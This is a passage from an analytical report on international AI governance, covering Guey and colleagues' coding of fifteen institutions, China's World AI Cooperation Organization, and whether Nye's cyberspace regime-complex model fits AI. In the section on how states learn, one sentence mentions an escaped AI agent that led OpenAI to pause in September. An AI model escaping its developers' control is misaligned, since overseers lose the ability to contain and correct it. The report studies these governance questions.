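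On this evidence, neither hierarchy nor division of labor gives AI governance much order. The lack of hierarchy is unsurprising, because few of the institutions have binding rules to rank. The weak division of labor matters more for the dispute over a central agency. In their Carnegie Endowment paper, Klein and Patrick defended a network partly because institutions with different skills could divide the work. The count does not refute their argument, which was about what governments should arrange, but it does suggest that the institutions had not divided the work on their own.

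This may be a stage that young institutions pass through. Many began by writing principles, and these tend to look alike. Guey and colleagues cite a 2019 study of 84 sets of ethics guidelines by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena. It found apparent agreement on a few principles, but wide disagreement about what they meant and how to apply them. Two institutions that do the same job on paper could therefore be pursuing different aims, which would be worse than duplication and would not show up in a count of functions.

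The concentration in Europe would mean less if it were a concentration of headquarters rather than members. UNESCO, for example, has its headquarters in Paris, but nearly every state in the world belongs to it.

A total of a hundred institutions means little without a comparison. In the handbook chapter *The AI governance regime complex*, Geith (2026) compares AI with other policy issues that cross borders and considers what AI's features imply for effective governance. If AI has many more institutions than other fields of the same age, this would support Cihon and colleagues' warning that poorer governments and civil society groups lack the resources to follow them all. If it has about as many, the warning would apply to international politics in general.

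### Fifteen institutions and one index

Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, focused more on what institutions stand for than on how they connect. They chose cases that were international, had made at least one explicit commitment on AI, and were among the most prominent of their kind. They also made sure to include four groups: Western and like-minded bodies, UN bodies open to all states, regional strategies from the Global South, and initiatives led by China.

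They coded each case from a public document on three questions:

- **Who may join?** Some bodies admit states that share certain values, and others admit states with certain capabilities, states from one region, or any state at all. Guey and colleagues also place each case on a scale of breadth from 0, for a narrow club, to 1, for universal membership.
- **How complete is it as an institution?** The "formalization" score, out of 5, counts how many of five things a case has: a budget, a secretariat, a published charter, rules for voting and a settled list of members.
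- **What does it emphasize?** The coders gave 0, 0.5 or 1 for the weight that a founding document places on each of seven groups of principles. Five of these go into an index of orientation.

The index is

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

An institution has a negative score if it leans toward protecting rights and preventing harm, and a positive score if it leans toward national sovereignty and wider access to AI.

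The European Union's AI Act has the lowest possible score, −2.0. That score requires a 0 on each of the first three principles and the maximum of 1 on each of the other two: (0 + 0 + 0) − (1 + 1) = −2.

China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) scores +2.0, but different combinations of marks could produce that total. It might have full marks for the first three principles and for safety, and none for rights: (1 + 1 + 1) − (0 + 1) = 2. Or it might have full marks for sovereignty and development and none for the rest: (1 + 1 + 0) − (0 + 0) = 2. In the first case, WAICO would give safety as much weight as the EU does; in the second, it would ignore safety. The first is probably closer, because the Chinese action plan that accompanied the proposal lists "safety and controllability" among its principles.

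These are nine of the fifteen cases:

| Case | Who may join | Orientation | Breadth | Formalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | Club | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative | Any state | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Any state | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Any state | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
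| Global Partnership on AI | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Shared values | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | Region | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues also give each case a separate score from 0 to 2 for development, and this shows the clearest pattern. None of the eight Western and like-minded cases scores 2, and six score 0. Of the other seven, all but the guide by the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) score 2. This fits the UN advisers' finding about membership. The best-organized institutions have few poor members and do not focus mainly on poor countries' access to AI.

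Guey and colleagues' main conclusion is that WAICO would fill a gap. They find that only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative combine universal membership with an emphasis on sovereignty and development, and the initiative is only a declaration. They conclude that the field is acquiring a second center, or "pole".

UNESCO's recommendation makes that place look less empty. It is open to every state, gets full marks for development and scores +1.0. Guey and colleagues describe this as near the center, yet they put the Global Partnership on AI, at −1.0, firmly among the Western bodies. Treating the two differently is partly justified because the index adds three principles and subtracts only two, so it runs from −2 to +3. An institution that gave full weight to all five would score +1. If the neutral point is halfway along the scale, at +0.5, UNESCO is nearer the center than the Global Partnership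 is. But UNESCO is also only half a point from the 2023 initiative, the smallest difference a coder can record.

The choice of cases also limits what the comparison can prove. The sample deliberately includes four blocs, so it will tend to show blocs, and the hundred or so institutions left out of the sample might fall between them. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that they coded a cross-section and have not yet tested whether other coders would give the same scores.

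Guey and colleagues do discuss one missing institution at length, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). It has nearly every state as a member and works to close the digital divide, so it might already occupy WAICO's place. They reply that the ITU is a technical agency within the UN system, not a general body for making rules on AI. That distinction was reasonable in June 2026, when nobody knew what WAICO would do, but it has since become harder to maintain.

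### The World AI Cooperation Organization since June 2026

WAICO did not exist when Guey and colleagues coded it, so they relied on Premier Li Qiang's July 2025 announcement and related Chinese statements. For several of the other cases, they had legal texts that governments had negotiated line by line. Founders can easily promise openness to everyone in a proposal, but governments negotiating a treaty have to settle who decides and who pays, and they often add conditions as they bargain. Guey and colleagues tried to limit the problem by judging every institution's aims from its statement of purpose and scoring its mechanisms separately. This makes the sources more comparable, but a founder's stated purpose is still weak evidence of what an organization will do.

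Representatives of 29 countries then signed a treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The next day President Xi Jinping announced the organization at a conference on AI. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, calling it a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative.

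Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it and that there were 38 founding members, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

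The agreement gives WAICO a Council to make decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, adds that WAICO had not yet settled its leadership. Guey and colleagues had given it one point out of five for formalization. With a charter, a secretariat and a list of members, it would now earn at least three, the same as the UN's dialogue and panel. But the measure captures little, because an organization gets the points once its founding documents provide for these things, even if it has not yet hired anyone.

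Guey and colleagues made three predictions that readers could use to judge their account. They expected most members to be developing countries that Western-led bodies had largely left out. They also expected no political test for joining, and little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, whose founders were mostly rich democracies.

All three have held up so far. SESEC lists 37 members: 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The agreement lets any state join, but no member belongs to the G7 or the European Union. Of the members, only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia had also joined the Global Partnership.

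These predictions were fairly safe. China had said from the start that WAICO would be open to all and serve the Global South, and reports had already described the regions its invited members came from. Predicting which large developing countries would stay out would have been a harder test. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates all belong to BRICS, the group of emerging economies whose statement on AI has the same orientation score as WAICO, but none of them is on SESEC's list, and neither are most African states.

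The membership also shows a weakness in how breadth is coded. WAICO scores 1.00 because any state may join, but only about a fifth of the UN's members have done so. A Chinese research center, cited by SESEC, estimates that the 37 members have nearly half the world's land and people. The population estimate looks too high, because the members have roughly 3.3 billion people, about 40 percent of the world's total. Of those, 1.4 billion live in China.

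What WAICO plans to do bears on the comparison with the ITU. SESEC lists three priorities:

- training, joint research and other help for countries that lack AI capacity
- matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, including through industrial cooperation and open-source projects
- supporting the UN's work on AI and the Global Digital Compact

WAICO's tasks do not include making rules. If the ITU does not count because it is a technical agency with practical tasks, it is unclear why WAICO should. Guey and colleagues describe a place for a general organization that governs AI, but WAICO may turn out to be mainly a provider of aid and a market for Chinese technology. SESEC compares it to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of infrastructure projects abroad, and leaves open whether members will influence its standards or simply adopt Chinese ones.

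Guey and colleagues considered whether WAICO would compete with the Western clubs, complement the UN, or help developing countries agree on common positions. They thought the third was most likely, and called WAICO "less a rival rule-book than a caucus with an address". If WAICO did compete, it would be a case of contested multilateralism, in which states challenge an institution by building another. The agreement's support for the UN and Guterres's presence at the signing count somewhat against that reading. But China gives up little by supporting the UN, because the UN's own AI bodies cannot require it to do anything.

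### The main institutions in December 2026

WAICO joins a group of institutions that differ widely in form. The most prominent have few powers to compel anyone:

| Institution | Form | What it does | Recent position |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Expert body | Assesses evidence on AI | Has begun meeting; Guterres wants a stronger system built on it |
| UN global dialogue | Meeting of all UN members | Discusses policy | Held its first session in 2026 |
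| AI summits | Series of meetings with different hosts | Produce declarations and voluntary commitments | Moved from "safety" in 2023 to "action" in 2025 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Cooperation among government institutes | Shares methods for testing models | Britain and the United States have renamed their institutes |
| Council of Europe convention | Treaty | Ties AI policy to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Open for signature since 2024 |
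| WAICO | Organization founded by treaty | Plans training, joint research and industrial cooperation | 38 founding members; China has ratified |

Of the two treaties in this group, the Council of Europe convention commits governments to standards in their own use and regulation of AI, while the WAICO agreement mainly sets up an organization. A state could join both without contradicting itself, but the states most attracted to one have so far had little interest in the other.

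Some of the older institutions have begun to combine. The Global Partnership on AI merged its work with the OECD's in 2024, so two of the fifteen cases that Guey and colleagues coded separately now have much the same members and staff. Mergers like this reduce duplication among the Western bodies but do not connect them with WAICO.

A count of international institutions also leaves out some important arrangements. The accord on self-regulation that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026 is a domestic agreement, so it would not qualify for Guey and colleagues' list. But it covers companies that build many of the most capable models, which are also used in other countries, and it could easily affect frontier AI more than most of the fifteen cases do. The same is true of American chip export controls, which are national policy and appear in none of the counts.

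### When would AI not be a regime complex?

A skeptic could say that this proves very little, because every important subject has many international institutions. If the term "regime complex" fits any group of them, it adds nothing to the word "many". Measuring scale, diversity and density does not remove the problem, because every group has some amount of each.

The term "regime complex" is useful only if evidence could show that it doesn't apply. Raustiala and Victor's definition required institutions to overlap partially, share a subject and have no hierarchy among them, and any of these conditions could turn out not to hold.

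If one institution's rules overrode the others' and the others accepted this, AI would have a single regime, perhaps with narrower agreements nested inside it. A general AI organization that could settle conflicts among all the other institutions would have this effect, but an agency for frontier models alone would not, because the institutions for weapons, trade and human rights would stay outside its authority.

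If no two institutions shared members or tasks, AI would have a set of separate regimes rather than a regime complex. Parts of the field may already be separate, such as the talks on autonomous weapons and the work on standards for business software. A careful map might therefore show several small regime complexes where people now speak of one. But Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg found a weak division of labor, which suggests more overlap, because institutions with similar functions are likely to overlap.

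The stricter definition of a regime complex by Orsini, Morin and Young also requires at least the potential for problems between the regimes. AI governance easily meets this requirement. The monitoring of conflict, coordination and gaps that Cihon and colleagues proposed in 2020 would show whether such problems actually occur.

The most serious challenge to calling AI governance a regime complex is that its institutions may not all share a subject. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that AI governance is a regime complex on its commercial side but not on its strategic side. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) On the commercial side, standards bodies, the EU AI Act, company ethics boards and an American framework for managing risk overlap, and the term describes them reasonably well. On the strategic side, the paper finds rival security systems: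 NATO's military AI against China's, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance against Russia's cyber forces, and American export controls against China's effort to make its own chips. These systems do not govern a common problem, because each side is trying to defeat the other's.

This is a sound use of the definition, and the evidence it specifies could decide the question. But the claim that strategic AI falls outside regime complexes altogether goes too far. The United States, Russia and China all take part in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Rivals can arm against each other and still share an institution, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons. Military and commercial uses are also hard to separate, because an army and a business can use the same general-purpose model.

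Guey and colleagues predicted little overlap between WAICO and the Global Partnership, and took this as a sign of a second pole. If the two groups kept moving apart, they would eventually look more like two blocs than one regime complex. For now, the UN's dialogue and panel, UNESCO's recommendation, and the few countries that have joined both sides connect them. WAICO's members could weaken those links by writing their own rules on AI and sending only token delegations to the UN.

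## Is AI enough like cyberspace for the comparison to hold?

The comparison holds fairly well for technical standards and most commercial uses of AI, but poorly for the dangers of frontier models. Nye argued for loose arrangements in cyberspace on the assumption that governments could handle its issues separately, and that an agreement among some of them would help even if others stayed out. Both assumptions are weaker for AI, because one model can serve almost any purpose and a single careless developer can cause some kinds of harm.

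When Nye himself wrote about AI, he compared it with nuclear technology instead. In a 2024 Arab News column, *AI demands new thinking when it comes to national security*, he cited the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, its inspections, and a 1978 agreement among the leading nuclear countries to restrain their most sensitive exports. He thought this record suggested "some paths for AI", despite obvious differences between the two technologies. The column is about national security, where the nuclear comparison is a natural one, and it does not mention regime complexes.

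### What Nye's argument depends on

Nye never listed the conditions under which loose arrangements work, but his 2014 paper relies on at least five:

- Part of the subject has rules that everyone gains from obeying. In cyberspace this is the core regime for domain names and standards, which keeps the network running whatever else states disagree about.
- The other issues are separable, so a quarrel over one need not stop cooperation on another.
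- Entry is cheap. Companies, criminals and volunteers control much of what happens, so a treaty among governments could not cover it all.
- States have time to learn what their interests are.
- Partial cooperation brings partial benefits, so like-minded states can start without the rest.

### Rules that everyone gains from obeying

A country that abandons the Internet's common standards loses its connection to everyone else, so the standards need little outside enforcement. The closest equivalent in AI is the set of protocols that connect AI systems to other software and to each other.

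*Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework* (Sabbah and Uziel, 2026) adapts the three layers into which the legal scholar Yochai Benkler divided the Internet in 2000: physical infrastructure, a "logical" layer of software and standards, and content. The Internet's logical layer consists of open standards such as TCP/IP, the rules by which computers exchange data. In AI, a few companies' proprietary models dominate this layer, though it also has open parts, including the programming tools PyTorch and TensorFlow, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which links models to outside data and tools.

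Companies have begun to develop the open parts together. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports shared software, announced an Agentic AI Foundation with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others. It will work on common tools and standards for AI agents, which carry out a series of tasks on their own. The foundation resembles the Internet Engineering Task Force, where engineers and companies write the standards and governments have little influence.

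The incentive to follow common protocols is weaker for AI than for the Internet, however. A network is useless to someone who cannot connect to it, but a model can write, translate or analyze data without connecting to another model. A country that rejected the protocols would lose convenience and some customers, but it could still have powerful AI.

These standards also deal with compatibility, while many people who want international rules for AI worry about safety. Compatibility is a coordination problem, in which everyone wants to do what the others do, like drivers choosing a side of the road. Safety is harder, because a developer who skips expensive tests saves time and money while other people bear much of the risk. Safety rules therefore need monitoring or penalties, which the Internet's technical standards mostly work without.

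According to Digital Watch's *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice*, Renata Mielli, of Brazil's Internet steering committee, thinks the Internet principles of freedom and interoperability can transfer to AI but net neutrality may not. Net neutrality requires a network to treat all traffic alike, but a model's answers depend on choices its developer made in training.

### Separate issues, shared chips and models

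Some AI issues are as separate from one another as any in cyberspace. A government can restrict facial recognition in shops whatever it thinks about autonomous weapons. The comparison is harder to sustain for rules on computing power and general-purpose models, which nearly all uses of AI share.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls computing power "the substrate of the digital economy", which by one estimate makes up about a tenth of US output. Limits on some kinds of computing could therefore do economic harm far beyond the use that prompted them. For example, the US justified its controls on chip exports by the military uses of AI, but they also restrict Chinese companies that want the chips for ordinary business.

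Models connect issues in the same way. Chesterman describes a public dispute in early 2026 between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic over the military use of Claude, its general-purpose model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the military not to use it for lethal decisions or domestic mass surveillance. One product therefore raised questions about war, privacy and a company's control over its customers. Even a rule on one commercial use can have wider effects than intended. Sabbah and Uziel give the example of a fairness rule, which might require a developer to change the underlying model's training data.

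Rivals may find it hard to keep even safety research separate from other issues. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives four reasons for them to be wary of cooperating. Joint work could make AI more capable everywhere, help one side more than the other, expose secrets about other technologies, or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm.

In Nye's defense, the Internet was a general-purpose technology too. The same cables carry trade, propaganda and attacks, yet governments could negotiate about crime without settling their differences over war because they wrote rules for conduct, not for the cables. AI issues are just as separable when rules apply to a particular use, such as hiring or medical diagnosis. They become hard to separate when governments act earlier, on chips or models. Nye's condition therefore fails mainly for dangers that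 governments have to prevent before anyone uses the model.

### Who can build AI, and who can use it?

Nye linked the large role of private groups in cyberspace to the low cost of entry. Building the best AI models is expensive, but using models nearly as good is cheap.

Chesterman finds that control over computing power, cloud services, and model development and deployment at the frontier is concentrated in a few firms and jurisdictions. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Expertise is less concentrated than chips. Nye wrote in his column that China had plenty of bright young engineers and was furthest behind in advanced chips, and that experts he had met put it a year or two behind the United States overall.

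Open-weight models spread these abilities much more widely. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run and change the model. Epoch AI, a research group, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

The gap in hacking ability is similar. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June. It did about as well as a closed model from February on short tasks, and matched one from the previous November on longer exercises in simulated networks. It was therefore four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap for a newer model, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months, so the lag is not shrinking steadily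 on every measure.

These figures compare only release dates. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes release dates from the time an attacker needs to switch to another model, and from the attacks people actually carry out and the defenses they put in place. A criminal group might take months to start using a new model, or might not have needed it.

Entry at the frontier could also become cheaper. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) discusses ways to train models without one huge data center and lists start-ups working on them, such as Gensyn, which had raised $43 million, and Prime Intellect, which had raised $20 million. Those sums are small for frontier development, but if the methods succeed, the kind of inspections that Belfield proposed would be less effective.

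Frontier AI is concentrated enough that a small group of governments and companies could make an agreement covering nearly all of the newest models. This weakens the case for loose arrangements. But the spread of open-weight models limits how long such an agreement would matter. If only the leaders held back a dangerous ability, others might have it within a year.

### How long do states have to learn?

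Nye compared cyberspace in 2014 with nuclear weapons in about 1960. A nuclear test ban followed within three years, so the comparison implied that patience might lead to agreement on cyberspace too.

Where AI falls on the nuclear timeline depends on the starting date. Chesterman writes that governments began to take advanced models seriously around 2022, when ChatGPT arrived. Counting from then, AI has reached the equivalent of 1949, four years after Hiroshima, when the American nuclear monopoly ended. Counting from 2014, when UN members took up autonomous weapons, it has reached the equivalent of 1957, when the International Atomic Energy Agency was founded. Neither date is much help in predicting how fast states will learn.

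The speed of the technology is better evidence. AISI measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete, judged by how long they take human experts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which raises the growth in a year from a little less than threefold to nearly sixfold. Over three years, the time between Nye's 1960 and the test ban, the later rate would multiply task length by about 200. The trend may not last that long, but AISI's estimate changed greatly in three months. Governments are therefore trying to learn about something that specialists have trouble forecasting even a year ahead.

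Kerry and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from AI's speed, since they think only a network of institutions can keep up with it. Networks can act faster than treaties. Government institutes, for example, can share a new test in weeks, far faster than the UN talks on autonomous weapons have moved. But neither Nye nor Kerry and colleagues say how much delay is tolerable, so their arguments don't show whether networks are fast enough.

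States also learn from things that go wrong, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 did much to bring about the test ban. This kind of learning requires failures that are frightening but survivable. AI has already produced some, such as the escaped agent that led to OpenAI's pause in September. If the first serious failure were a catastrophe, states would have much less chance to learn from it.

### When one defector is enough

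Nye expected like-minded states to adopt norms first and extend them to others later. This works when each new member reduces the harm. If eight of ten equally large countries stop their police from using a biased system, about 80 percent of the people at risk are better off, whatever the other two do.

Other harms can come from a single source. Suppose ten developers could each cause a disaster, independently and with the same probability *p*. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>. If *p* is 1 percent, the total risk is about 10 percent, and persuading eight of the ten to stop cuts it to 2 percent. Partial cooperation then helps nearly as much as it does with the police. But if *p* is 50 percent, the total risk is 99.9 percent, and the same agreement reduces it only to 75 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that partial agreements help least when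 the outsiders are the most likely to cause the harm.

The calculation also assumes that the outsiders behave the same way whatever the others do. The outsiders might instead gain customers and hurry to take the lead, or slow down because they had been learning from the leaders' models.

| Risk | What an agreement among most countries achieves | What one outsider can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Biased or intrusive uses | Protects people in the countries that join | Harm mainly its own population |
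| Cybercrime that uses AI | Better defenses and fewer safe havens | Shelter criminals who attack abroad |
| Autonomous weapons | Fewer weapons and clearer limits | Use them in war and tempt others to follow |
| Release of a dangerous model | Some delay | Give everyone a copy |
| Loss of human control over an AI system | Fewer developers taking the risk | Cause a disaster that crosses borders |

Releasing a dangerous model is the clearest case of a risk that needs only one defector. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers cannot take back published weights. Hosting sites can remove their copies, which stops many casual users, but copies elsewhere remain. The developer also cannot make people install a fix. Once one company has released its model, it makes little difference how many careful companies keep similar ones private.

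Biological weapons may be worse still, because a very small group might be able to carry out an attack. Nye's column quotes a RAND warning that recreating a virus similar to smallpox could cost as little as $100,000, while developing a complex vaccine could cost more than $1 billion. Nye wrote in 2014 that attack was also cheaper than defense in cyberspace, but there he could point to ways of containing an attacker. Banks slowed traffic from suspicious addresses and cut off repeat offenders, and volunteers formed a group to fight a computer worm called Conficker. A contagious virus would leave much less time for that kind of response.

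Milton Mueller's Internet Governance Project thinks defection would defeat any general pause in AI development. Anthropic said in June 2026 that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI. *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), the group's reply, quotes an earlier article arguing that every government and every firm in the computer industry would have to comply, that each would have "a strong incentive to defect", and that nobody could force a powerful state to obey. The group had once campaigned for a neutral international organization to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and learned that the hard part was getting rival states to commit, even when everyone could see what the institution needed to do.

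This is a strong objection to a pause on all AI, but it overstates how many participants a narrower pause would need. Most firms in the computer industry cannot train a frontier model, so a pause on frontier training would need only the few that can and those close enough behind to overtake them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that coordination requires attention to the gaps in regulation, though not identical regulation everywhere.

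### Six AI issues on Nye's measures

The table below scores six AI issues on Nye's four measures. The scores are this report's own illustration, not a published finding, and other readers could reasonably change several of them.

Depth is high if there is one coherent set of rules, medium if there are shared general rules but no agreement on how to apply them, and low if there are few or no common rules. Breadth is high if nearly all the important states or companies accept the norms, medium if many do but some important ones do not, and low if only a few do. Fabric is tight where states are in control and loose where private groups are. "Unclear" means outsiders have no good way to check compliance.

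| Issue | Fabric | Depth | Breadth | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards for connecting AI agents | Loose | Medium | Medium | Unclear |
| Ethics and rights in everyday uses | Mixed | Medium | High | Low |
| Safety of frontier models | Loose | Low | Medium | Unclear |
| Release of model weights | Loose | Low | Low | Low |
| Autonomous weapons | Tight | Medium | Medium | Low |
| AI in nuclear command | Tight | Low | Low | Unclear |

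Standards for agents score only medium for depth because, although the new foundation brings them together, Sabbah and Uziel describe a growing set of proposed protocols. The foundation members they name are all American companies, which limits breadth, and the foundation is too new for anyone to judge compliance. Ethics scores high for breadth because all of UNESCO's members adopted its recommendation, but only medium for depth because governments apply shared principles such as fairness differently. It scores low for compliance because few members had worked with UNESCO on its tools, though this evidence is indirect, since a country could follow the recommendation without UNESCO's help.

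Companies make most of the decisions about frontier safety. The G7's code for developers has support from many other governments, but it is voluntary. The American review of new models is also voluntary, and the Internet Governance Project says it can last up to 30 days before a company shares a model with other partners. The standard for which models qualify is classified, so outsiders cannot tell how well the system works. Norms on releasing weights are weaker. Chesterman describes an unenforced Biden-era rule that covered the weights of only some advanced closed models, and companies in China and the United States publish the weights of other models.

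On autonomous weapons, the law of war supplies general rules and recent UN talks added a definition, but some major military powers oppose binding limits. Compliance with the idea that a person should make the final decision looks poor. Nye reported that Russian jamming had led Ukrainian forces to program devices to fire autonomously, and Chesterman thinks many governments quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of such weapons because they sympathized with its cause. The score for nuclear command is based on a November 2024 joint statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, which affirmed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. QOSHE's *Why the US and China must confront the growing risks of AI* (2026) calls the statement modest. A single shared principle gives little depth, and neither country can easily check the other's compliance.

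None of the six issues comes close to Nye's scores for domain names and standards. They also differ from his table in fabric. States tightly controlled war, the cyberspace issue with the most destructive potential, whereas private companies control frontier AI models and the release of their weights. An agreement among governments would therefore do little unless those governments also made the companies comply.

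### Does the idea stop at strategic AI?

In *High vs. Low AGI*, Antonio Max claims that strategic AI falls outside the regime complex. He bases this on an old distinction between "high politics", which concerns security and survival, and "low politics", which covers trade and technical cooperation. He adds a theory from psychology that people think concretely about what they deal with directly and abstractly about what is far away. On this view, engineers who solve problems with foreign colleagues see particular people and systems, while military planners see an abstract enemy.

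Max infers that cooperation on commercial AI will rarely make military rivals trust one another. Conflict over military AI can spread to commercial AI, but only when leaders decide to spread it, as the United States did when it restricted chip exports in 2022. He therefore expects "fragmented coexistence", in which useful work on commercial standards continues alongside uncontrolled military competition. His model is how the European Union and Russia kept up trade and energy links during a long political crisis.

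That example is now out of date, because Max relies on a study from 2020. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU imposed wide sanctions and cut most of its purchases of Russian gas. The separation between trade and security had lasted for some years but then largely collapsed, so commercial cooperation on AI may not survive a serious crisis either.

Max counts the Five Eyes alliance among the security systems that no regime complex can contain, but Nye included it in his map of the regime complex for cyberspace. If open rivalry ruled out a regime complex, much of cyberspace would not have belonged to one either. It is simpler to treat strategic AI as the part of the AI regime complex with the weakest norms.

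Rivals also have some reasons to cooperate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that cooperation can reduce both the dangers of advanced AI and the chance that an opponent gains a decisive advantage. Mutual deterrence could give rivals time to cooperate. Cooperation depends on leaders seeing the danger in the same way, and there is little evidence that they do. Shumaker's *Anthropic's Call for a Global AI Pause*, a law firm's note to clients, says that Donald Trump discussed cooperation on AI safety during a visit to Beijing in 2026, but Ferguson saw little sign of an arms control agreement that June.

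Max is still right that progress on commercial AI does not show that military AI is under control. The table above gives some support to this, because ethics has much more breadth than nuclear command, and averaging the two would hide that difference.

### Is AI just computing?

Milton Mueller thinks AI needs no regime of its own. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he argues that what people call AI is an outgrowth of a worldwide digital system made up of computing devices, networks, data and software. He writes that "'AI governance' is just digital governance." On this view, AI is part of cyberspace, so there are no two separate things to compare.

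Mueller published this argument in *It's just distributed computing*, which uses three short case studies to show that large-scale machine learning has been around since the rise of the Internet and raised the same concerns then. The paper also examines five proposals for governing AI and concludes that controlling AI's capabilities would mean controlling all four parts of the system. Mueller would rather regulate particular applications, which leaves decisions spread among many institutions and gives people more freedom to experiment.

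Much of this is persuasive. Privacy, bias and manipulation were all problems before chatbots, and existing laws cover many of them. According to Chesterman, Maas's book makes the related point that AI, unlike space travel or early cyberspace, mostly speeds up activities that already fall within some country's jurisdiction.

Regulating applications works less well for harms that come from what a general-purpose model can do. If someone uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, that use is already a crime, so a rule about applications adds nothing. Testing the model before its release might help, but that means regulating a capability. Regulating capabilities doesn't require control over all computing. The American review applies only to models above a threshold, and the proposals for international inspection target the largest training runs, which very few organizations can afford.

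Mueller's warning would become more serious if that changed. If smaller developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, governments would have to lower the threshold, and more and more ordinary computing would exceed it. The Internet Governance Project compares the current direction of American policy with the decades when the government treated strong encryption as a weapon and tried to keep it from civilians.

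The disagreement also depends on how dangerous people think AI is. In *The Myth of AGI*, Mueller argues that fears of an all-powerful AI rest on three related fallacies. Someone who agrees will see no reason to accept the drawbacks of controlling capabilities, but someone who sees even a modest chance of losing control over AI may accept a good deal of interference with computing to prevent it.

### Two systems that change together

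Nazli Choucri, a political scientist at MIT, gives a different reason not to treat AI and cyberspace as separate cases. Choucri (2024), in *Power and governance in the age of AI*, describes cyberspace and international relations as two systems that "co-evolve", each changing the other. But cyberspace develops faster than states can make rules for it, and large technology companies fill the gap, exercising authority without being accountable to the public. AI is closely tied to the Internet, and Choucri expects it to make this imbalance much worse, particularly as open models let almost anyone innovate without restriction.

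Choucri wants the companies to submit basic rules on accountability and transparency for public review. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence International Accord* summarizes an earlier proposal for an international accord on AI, which was meant to involve companies and civil society as well as governments. The accord was also meant to be consistent with the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, so it would have built on an existing cyber institution.

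Co-evolution describes the process well but is hard to test, because almost any change in technology or politics would fit it. It also gives too little weight to the recovery of state power. Since 2014 governments have taken firmer control of the UN's cyber bodies, and the US government has shown it can decide which countries get the best AI chips. Companies have gained authority over AI while states have gained authority over parts of cyberspace, so authority does not always shift in one direction.

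Choucri's account does recognize that AI is changing cyberspace itself, which a side-by-side comparison leaves out. The models that AISI tests can find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks, and these abilities are growing quickly. The emergency response teams on Nye's map and the diplomats in the UN's permanent cyber forum will have to deal with AI whether or not governments create a separate institution for it.
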